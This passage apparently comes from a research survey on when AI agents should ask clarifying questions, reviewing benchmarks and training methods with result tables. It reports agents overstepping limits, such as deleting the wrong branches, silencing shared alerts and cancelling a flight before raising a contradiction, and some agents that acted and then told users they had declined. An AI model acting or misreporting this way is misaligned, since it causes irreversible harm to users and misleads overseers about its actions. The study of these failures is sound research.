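| Action clearest | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
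| Less potential damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| More potential damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

A vague target did by far the most harm. Part of the fall in safe success, from 67.9% to 8.6%, is built into the test. If the user says only "the old one" and several branches fit, an agent that acts can be right only by luck. More worryingly, the agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, where Inform's parser would have asked "Which do you mean?" Multiplying the columns shows that the agent broke a boundary in about 54% of all runs with the vaguest target, compared with about 23% when the user named the target exactly.

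The agent usually made both errors in the same run. Every run in which it acted either succeeded safely or broke a boundary, so with the vaguest target, 91.4% of those runs broke one. The agent had the wrong target in 75.1% of them and went too far in 87.0%, so it must have done both in about 71%. For example, an agent that deletes every branch matching "the old one" makes both errors.

Leaving the action vague mattered less, because the target often made it clear. If a user mentions that a particular stale branch still exists, there are few things they could want done with it.

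Greater potential damage barely changed how often the agents acted. By Horvitz's formula, they should have acted less often in the riskier versions, but they acted in 64.0% of those runs and 65.5% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the other two because it has only two levels and only the wording differed, so an agent that inspected the project found the same files either way.

Agents went too far much more often on some kinds of task than on others, however the user phrased the request. For most kinds, such as tidying a list of issues or deleting a build file, they did so in between 14% and 38% of all runs. The figure rose to 59.8% for tasks involving live traffic and deployments, and to 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend and not a precise estimate. Their explanation is that a branch is a single object, whereas the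 rules for routing traffic or sending alerts are shared, so an agent that edits those rules to silence one alert can easily silence others.

### Why agents ask about targets

Agents that did not act rarely refused outright. They either asked a question or stopped without asking, for example after describing what they would do. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the other two kinds of wording had less consistent effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model running in Anthropic's program Claude Code, asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, and 49.6% when it was vaguest. Its rate of asking rose only from 42.0% to 47.1% between the lower and higher levels of damage.

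Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ask about a missing target because it can see the candidates. For example, it can list the three old branches and ask which one the user means. It has no such list when the user's wish is vague. A warning that the project is shared also doesn't prompt a question, because no fact is missing.

This explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers did not test it separately. It also describes a weakness, since an agent can be sure which shared branch the user means and still have good reason to check before deleting it. The agents in UnderSpecBench behaved as if they had TADS's rating of how well an object suits a command, but not its separate mark for dangerous actions.

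### The same model in different software

Developers often call the program that runs a model's commands a harness. Ji and colleagues ran two models in two harnesses each, the model maker's own and an independent one called OpenCode. The percentages below are shares of all runs:

| Model and harness | Safe success | Broke a boundary | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
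| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Codex-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked questions three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as it did in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option, and they recommend that harnesses include a dedicated tool for asking questions.

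But the extra questions did not reduce boundary violations. Codex-5.1-mini broke a boundary in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex, evidently because some questions replaced correct actions. A harness can make a model ask more often without making it ask at the right times, and later experiments have tried to improve the timing.

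The Chinese model DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes but also broke the most boundaries, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

These figures probably don't predict how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and newer models have overtaken all three tested. The researchers switched off the confirmation prompts that many users see, and left out the background knowledge a real operator would have about who owns which branch. Each task has only one correct outcome, so a defensible alternative counts as an error. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so UnderSpecBench can't show whether asking would have led to a better result.

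### Detecting, asking and using the answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did provide answers. They divided the job into three steps: detecting that something is missing, asking for it, and using the answer.

The study used 500 reports of real software faults, each detailed enough for an expert to fix the fault, and had a language model shorten them. The summaries kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail, including error messages and code. The agents then got either the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user with access to the full report who could answer questions. The simulated user was another language model, instructed to say so if the report did not contain the answer.

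In the third condition, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, because they almost never asked otherwise. Every model then fixed significantly more faults than with the summary alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models at using the answers, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. Llama 3.1, an older open model from Meta, reached 54%.

To test detection, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full report or the summary and let them choose whether to ask. They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. In each cell of this table, the first figure is how often the agent failed to ask when it had only the summary, and the second is how often it asked although it had the full report:

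| Model | Told it may ask | Told to check that nothing is missing | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the three instructions worked like DWIM's setting for how close a spelling had to be to count as a match. With stronger encouragement to ask, the model missed fewer necessary questions but asked more needless ones. Llama went from asking about half the time to asking nearly always, largely regardless of whether anything was missing. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing faults when given full reports. Only Sonnet 4 both missed fewer necessary questions and asked fewer needless ones under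 the strongest instruction.

The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they may have missed some from agents that read the code first. Reading first worked well. Sonnet 4 looked through the project, then asked roughly four questions about what the software should do. When required to ask, Qwen immediately asked about six questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and learned only slightly more than Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know.

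Some models also made poor use of the answers they received. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It fixed 52% of the faults when it was given the file locations and 55% when it was not.

All six models are now old, and the simulated user was probably more patient than a real one. The summaries were also vaguer than most incomplete reports people write, so the gaps should have been easier to detect.

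### Research agents that answer a different question

A deep research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. It can't delete anyone's branch, but if it misunderstands the question, the user may not find out until they have read the whole report.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and reworded their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing information was the scope, such as a period or a group of patients, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some questions lacked more than one of these.

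The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests, gave both versions to three agents, and had a language model score every answer against the original question. Here is what happened on one of the tests, ResearchQA, when they removed all three kinds of detail at once:

| Agent | Score, full question | Score, vague question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
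|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two tests, the researchers also checked the citations of DR Tulu and GPT-5.4. About half of DR Tulu's citations and 70% of GPT-5.4's supported the claims attached to them, and removing details from the question made no significant difference. A reader who checked the sources would therefore not have learned that the agent had misjudged the question. In one example, the full question asked about inhaling the drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

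The agents' searches suggest how this happened. When questions were vaguer, fewer search terms came from the user's question, and more had no source in the question, earlier searches or the documents found. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the agents filled the gaps with whatever their training made likely. In Bayesian terms, they relied more on the prior as the input became less informative. Filling gaps this way is reasonable in itself, but the agents seldom told the user they had done it.

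In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Stating assumptions may not have caused the larger losses, since agents may have done so mainly where the gap was large, and a small gap is easier to fill correctly by luck. The scores also don't measure whether a stated assumption helps the user spot a wrong guess, as "(first opening the door)" does in a text adventure. However, a text adventure reports its guess within a second of the command, while a research agent may have written several pages based on its assumption before the user sees it.

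The share of agents that missed the gap is hard to interpret too, because a research question without its scope often looks complete. Someone who asks about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding might want exactly the broad answer the agent gave, whereas "Delete the old one" is visibly incomplete if there are three old branches. An agent that asked about scope every time would annoy the people who had already said what they wanted. The scores may also understate how well GPT-5.4 did, if they include the runs in which it asked a question and got no reply.

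### Holding back when something is wrong

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied missing details along with other reasons for an agent to stop, including contradictory instructions, conflicting evidence, broken tools and risks that emerge halfway through a job. They tested 17 models, some much stronger than those in UnderSpecBench, on simulated services such as travel booking and banking.

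The test consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and ask or decline on the other, which is identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting earns nothing, and acting at random earns at most 25%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. The best score was 69.4% on pairs with a missing detail and 53.3% on pairs with an ambiguous action. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and correctly held back on 59.1% of those they should not have. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at holding back than at acting.

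The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved an action, such as sending money or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information. The two groups contained different tasks, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in UnderSpecBench, but its result is similar and it covers larger models.

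Some agents held back too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The text adventure that picked up the forbidden crown had the same fault, but a player can type UNDO, while a traveller may not get the seat back. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then told the user they had declined.

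When the problem emerged during the task, 74% of the agents that failed had already received the relevant fact from a tool and went ahead anyway, so more information would not have prevented many of these failures.

### The newest models

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They adapted 100 software projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where clients had paid at least $4,000 for each project.

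Each project began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask any number of questions of a simulated client who knew all the requirements, and a second model checked every reply. The agent then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of the projects, Opus 5's in 63% and Fable 5.1's in 60%.

To find out how much the questions helped, the researchers ran two cheaper models under three conditions:

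| Model | No questions | With questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore eliminated more than half of the difference between an incomplete request and a complete one. The rest remained because the agents failed to ask some questions and did not use some answers well. In a separate check, each of the nine models tested gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

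These results show that recent models can ask useful questions when instructed to clarify the important details, but not whether they would do so unprompted. The results also don't account for the client's time and patience, because the simulated client answered every question.

Users also cannot fill some gaps themselves. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been worked out from the project.

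In the main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that tries the payment again. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. If asked whether customers should be charged only once, the user would obviously say yes, but the user doesn't know that the question matters, so the agent has to discover the problem by reading the records.

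The researchers built 64 tasks like this one. Eight leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one. The models could make up to four attempts, with a simulated user telling them what had gone wrong, but this feedback closed only part of the gap. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, not as a complete specification, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with following it literally. In many of the remaining failures, the agent never opened the relevant record, or it fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the rule behind it.

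*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found that agents overlook similar things. Before writing any code, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode were best at establishing what the user wanted and how far the change should go, and much worse at working out how the existing code was organized and what its data meant. Claude Code, averaged over six models, established only 54% of what it needed to know about the code's structure, and Codex 42%. Few users could have supplied those details if an agent had asked.

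## Experiments on when an AI agent should ask

LookOut could decide whether to ask by comparing one probability with two thresholds, because it offered only one service, just after the user had read an email. An AI agent may take a hundred actions on a job and could ask a different question before each one. Researchers have recently measured how much an answer helps at different points in a job, built agents that estimate a question's value before asking it, and trained models to ask better questions.

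### How quickly an answer loses its value

An agent might spend thirty actions building a table for a quarterly report, then learn that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second action would have saved nearly all of that work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures the effect of when an agent asks, using 84 tasks from three existing tests.

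Each task lacked one detail, which the researchers supplied partway through in a casual message from the user, such as a remark that the file should be CSV, not JSON. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed when it had full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured how much an answer helped, not whether the agent would think to ask. Each agent had three tries at a task and succeeded if at least one worked.

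The missing detail could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or some background knowledge. This table gives the main success rates on two of the tests:

| Test and missing detail | Never supplied | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
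| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

In MCP-Atlas, agents use online tools to do jobs that take 6 to 20 actions. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through, after the first or second action, did almost as well as those that had it from the start. Agents that learned it at 30% got about a quarter of the benefit, and those that learned it at 70% got none. Each figure for a late goal comes from only 18 combinations of task and model, so a success rate of 0.78 means 14 successes and 0.50 means nine.

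Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much of the agent's work already depends on the missing detail:

value of the answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the actions so far that depended on the detail. It rises quickly for the goal because nearly every action depends on it. Only some actions depend on a particular input, and the agent may find the right data by exploring. The researchers conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway, but the evidence is weak on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.36 with an answer at that point and 0.33 with no answer.

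The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. But in SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair faults in real software, they can rewrite code that turns out to be wrong, and late answers kept much more of their value. Even when the answer came 90% of the way through, agents did better with it than without it for all four kinds of missing detail. For constraints, their success rate was 0.68 with the answer and 0.56 without it. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer, whatever kind of detail is missing.

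The contradiction is a little weaker than it looks, because some of these repairs took only one action when the agent had full instructions. In those cases all five messages arrived after the first action, so the "late" answer was not late. But the abstract's claim has little other support. The clearest case of harm from a late answer is the last figure for inputs on MCP-Atlas, 0.25 against 0.33, a difference of about two successes in 28. An agent that discovers late in a job that it is missing information should probably still ask for it.

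The third test, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. It was too hard to show much, since even agents with full instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time. Gulati and colleagues also used it to see when models ask unprompted, running 100 sessions with each of three models on tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal that late would have lost most of its benefit.

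The researchers say GPT-5.2 asked too much, at 52%. That is hard to justify when every task was missing a detail, although agents could finish some tasks without it. GPT-5.2 did benefit less from its questions, since it succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### When people can take an interruption

The best time for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the user. Gulati and colleagues cite two older experiments on people. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that an interruption's effect on a task depends on when it arrives. Mark, Gudith and Klocke measured the effects of interrupted work in 2008, and their subtitle, "More Speed and Stress", suggests that the harm does not always appear as lost time.

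*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which a programming assistant approached developers 229 times without being asked. It did so after an ambiguous prompt, after the developer declined one of its edits, or when the developer was committing finished code. Developers were more receptive once they had finished writing and were reviewing their work. They took up 31% of the 39 approaches that followed a declined edit, and dismissed 62%.

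These were mostly offers of help, which a developer can safely ignore, whereas an agent that asks a question may be unable to continue without the answer. For such an agent, asking at the start of the job has an advantage that the success rates don't measure, because users who have just typed a request are still at the keyboard and thinking about the task. Twenty minutes later, they have to stop doing something else and remember what they wanted.

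### Battleship with questions

Even a well-timed question may not be worth asking. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied the choice between asking and acting in a cooperative version of *Battleship*, the board game in which players try to sink ships hidden on a grid. A captain who can't see the ships either fires at a square or asks a partner who sees the whole board a yes-or-no question. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs on 18 boards, and language models then played as captain on the same boards.

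The researchers wrote a program to help the models. It keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything the captain has learned, and uses them to estimate the chance that each square hides a ship. It also picks, from several questions that the model suggests, the one whose answer would narrow down the boards the most. Then it asks that question only if:

0.95 × (expected best chance of a hit after the answer) > best chance of a hit now

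The program multiplies the best chance of a hit it expects after an answer by 0.95, a small penalty for delay, and asks if the result is higher than its best chance now. Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of a hit, and an answer would raise the best chance to 50% on average. The penalty reduces 50% to 47.5%, which is still above 40%, so the program asks. If the best square already has a 60% chance and an answer would raise it only to 62%, the penalty reduces 62% to 58.9%, so the program fires.

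With the whole program, Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, beat people in 82% of comparable games, up from 8%. It also beat the much stronger GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone barely improved the models' targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1. When the program chose only the questions, the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o rose by less than 0.03, while the whole program raised Llama-4-Scout's from 0.37 to 0.76. The models had been getting useful answers and then firing at the wrong squares, much as Qwen 3 Coder searched for files whose locations the user had just supplied.

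Weaker models used nearly all the questions they were allowed, 14 or 15 a game, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them early. People and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later. Among the human pairs, though, those who asked more tended to score better, so the number of questions is a poor measure of skill.

*Battleship* suits this method unusually well. A program can generate possible boards and check what each question would reveal about them, but nobody can generate every goal a user might have. Almost anything the captain learns about the ships helps with the next shot, while in most other tasks some answers don't change what the agent should do.

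### Information that changes nothing

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help the agent choose.

Invented numbers can show the difference exactly. The early flight is expensive, so it is worth 0.7 to the user. The late flight is cheap and worth 1, or 0 if the user has to arrive before it lands. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance of such a deadline and a 50% chance that the user likes this airline. Each question bothers the user, which subtracts 0.05 from the total value.

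Researchers usually measure uncertainty in bits, with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. A question with two equally likely answers resolves one bit. The question about the deadline resolves only 0.72 bits, because the agent can already guess the answer.

With no questions, the agent should book the late flight, which is worth 0.8 on average. If it asks about the airline, it will book the late flight whatever the answer. If it asks about the deadline, it books the late flight 80% of the time, for a value of 1, and the early one 20% of the time, for 0.7:

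| Question | Uncertainty resolved | Average result | Result minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Preferred airline | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Arrival deadline | 0.72 bits | 0.94 | 0.89 |

An agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible asks about the airline. It learns more, but leaves the user slightly worse off than if it had asked nothing. An agent that considers the value of information asks about the deadline instead, because that answer is worth 0.14 (0.94 − 0.80), which is more than the 0.05 penalty for asking.

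### REVOIR

REVOIR, an assistant that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built from ordinary language models, does this calculation for requests in plain words. It needs no training. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, it worked as follows:

1. A language model reads the conversation and lists five things the user might mean.
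2. The model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to one, and treats them as probabilities.
3. The model suggests five clarifying questions. For each question, it imagines the reply of a user with each of the five intents.
4. After each imagined reply, REVOIR updates the probabilities, drafts an answer to the original request, and scores the draft against the possible intents.
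5. REVOIR averages these scores for each question and subtracts the cost of asking it. If the best question scores higher than answering at once, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it answers.

The user sets the penalty for long messages by stating how many words they are willing to read and write per message. The penalty is zero up to the limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. If the limit for replies is 50 words, a question that needs a 75-word reply has a penalty of 0.5, which is more than most answers could be worth.

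Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR as a household robot in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The robot had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A policy that other researchers had trained for this test satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a robot that always asked.

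The higher figures depended on the model first reading examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the robot that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. The examples probably gave the model a better prior, like the one a human cook uses to guess that a guest would like coffee with breakfast.

### Fewer questions when the user can correct

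In one version of the test with factual questions, the assistant's first answer was final. In the other, a simulated user could reply that the answer was not what they had meant, and the assistant could try again. The table shows averages per conversation for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with a limit of 300 words for the assistant's messages and 150 for the user's where the method uses one:

| Method | Final answer: questions | Score | Corrections allowed: questions | Corrections | Score |
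|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, aiming only to reduce uncertainty | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions once the user could correct it. The flight example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the agent books the late flight without asking, and a user with a deadline objects and gets the early flight instead. If the bother of correcting the agent lowers that user's result by 0.1, the average result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.92, which is better than the 0.89 from asking first. Acting first does better because only the one user in five whom the agent misunderstood has to correct it, whereas every user would have to answer a question. If the ticket is non-refundable and a correction lowers the result by 0.5, the average from acting first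 is only 0.84, and the agent should ask.

The same reasoning favoured guessing in a text adventure with UNDO, though REVOIR also learns from the correction before trying again.

The scores in the table hardly differ, so REVOIR's main benefit here is that it bothers the user less. This advantage shrinks with a smaller word limit. At 100 and 50 words, it asked 1.9 questions when its answer was final, and 1.0 when the user could correct it, but the corrections brought the total to 2.2. REVOIR also needs more computing. At the larger limit, the version with a final answer processed about eight times as much text as ordinary prompting. The extra computing may be worthwhile when a question would interrupt a busy person, but less so when the user is waiting for a quick reply.

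### Why more reasoning led to fewer questions

Many language models can reason at length before they reply, and users can often choose how much. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that, under ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning was set above "low". Its answers did not steadily improve with more reasoning either. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

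They suggest that the models use the extra effort to improve their answer to the interpretation they have already chosen, not to decide whether to ask. This fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Training may also contribute, since a model trained mostly on complete problems has had little need to ask.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could answer several readings of a question at once instead of asking which one the user meant. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors in four versions of the story. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize length, which helped, but covering all the readings is a reasonable way to answer a short factual question. This works only when the user can ignore the parts they didn't want, which isn't possible if an agent that should delete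 one branch deletes all three.

### Separating doubt from the work

REVOIR has an explicit step for deciding whether to ask. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave coding agents such a step by having a separate agent look for missing details. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on software faults whose reports lacked important details. A single agent that did everything fixed 61.2% of the faults, while the two agents together fixed 69.4%. The pair also asked fewer questions about simple faults and more about complex ones.

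An agent in the middle of a repair has a plan and a growing amount of code, so it may keep going for the same reason that GPT-5.4-mini did, while a separate agent has no repair to finish. The improvement might also come partly from the extra computing that a second agent uses.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, makes a similar separation within one model, using only prompts. Before each action, the agent reports how confident it is in the action and, separately, how uncertain it is about the request. An agent looking for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar ones, or because the user never mentioned a size. The agent should ask a question only in the second case, and a single confidence score wouldn't distinguish the two.

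The agent asks whenever its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold. Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. On the household tasks, measuring this uncertainty separately instead of using a single confidence figure raised F1, a score that falls with both missed and needless questions, by 73% on average. But the threshold is the same however serious a mistake would be, so a slightly unsure agent treats a shopping search and an irreversible purchase alike.

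Methods for detecting when an agent should ask are still unreliable. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. CONTRA instead generates a broad set of possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. The question about the airline fails this test because its answer would change nothing. With the same limit of five questions, CONTRA balanced missed and needless questions better than the older methods on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5.

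### What training rewards

Training changes the model itself, whereas all of these methods change what surrounds it. The model is rewarded for good behaviour over many practice conversations, and what it learns depends heavily on what earns the reward. Rewarding only the final result gives the model little help in working out which question mattered, or whether it needed to ask one.

CIGAsk, a method by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, adds two rewards to one for a correct answer. The first is for what the user's reply contributes. A fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with the reply and without it, and the question earns more the more the reply raises that likelihood. The copy stays fixed so that the reward doesn't drift as the model learns. The second reward is for asking at the right time:

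| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked a clarifying question on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Before this training, under ordinary prompting, the model asked more often on clear requests (41%) than on ambiguous ones (33%).

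This is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the requests in this set are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask a clarifying question for roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About six in ten of the users it questioned would have nothing to add, because their requests were already clear. The training also needs someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear, and the labels don't record how much the ambiguity matters.

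CLEAT, the method by Huang and colleagues, rewards a question according to how much it improves the outcome. During training, the software copies a conversation at the point where the agent might ask. In some copies the agent asks, and in the others it continues as it otherwise would, which may include asking later. The value of the question is the difference between the average results of the two groups. A small separate model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

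The value of a question can change as the agent learns. Asking for the user's reservation number becomes useless if the agent learns to find the reservation by itself, but more valuable if it learns to use answers better. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring this value during training. When the researchers stopped updating the small model after its initial training, scores fell by 1 to 7 points.

Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT with a 4-billion-parameter model in ten settings, and it had the best average score in all of them. Its margin was 13 points on travel planning, where it scored 64%, and under one point in some others. CLEAT uses predicted improvement to guide which questions to try in training. When they replaced this with an estimate of the information gained, the agent scored 2 to 3 points lower on airline and telephone customer service than it did with no guide. They suggest that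 informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write questions about incomplete bug reports, and used another model to fix the bugs. During training, they rewarded a question more if the report didn't already answer it, if it was specific to the bug, if it asked for the kinds of detail that most affect success, and if the user could probably answer it. Users can usually supply an error message, for example, but not the order in which the program's internal components run.

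| Who wrote the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did as well as GPT-5 while asking about 40% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell almost to what it was with no questions at all. They attribute this drop to the clutter that unanswerable questions add to the conversation. Clutter can't be the whole explanation, because the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 Nano's questions were also answerable 34% of the time, and they helped to fix 29.6% of the faults.

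The 37% figure means that even CLARITI's questions mostly asked for something the full report didn't contain or repeated what the agent already had. Some users could answer more of them because they know more than they wrote in the report, but a user who can usefully answer only one of three questions may not bother with the next three.

### Simulated users and real ones

Language models played the users in nearly all of these experiments. A simulated user is given a written goal, replies at once, and doesn't get tired of questions. Training methods depend on simulated users even more than tests do. CLEAT, for example, has to run the same conversation several times from the same point, and a real user would remember the first attempt.

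*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators built on language models, all playing the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and showed little of the frustration and ambiguity found in real customers. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were also more polite and asked more questions.

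In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a simulator that was only told to be uncooperative hardly affected the agents' performance, while one built to be uncooperative lowered it substantially. Comparisons of simulated and real users do not always find a large gap. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one in which people and their simulated twins responded to changes in similar ways.

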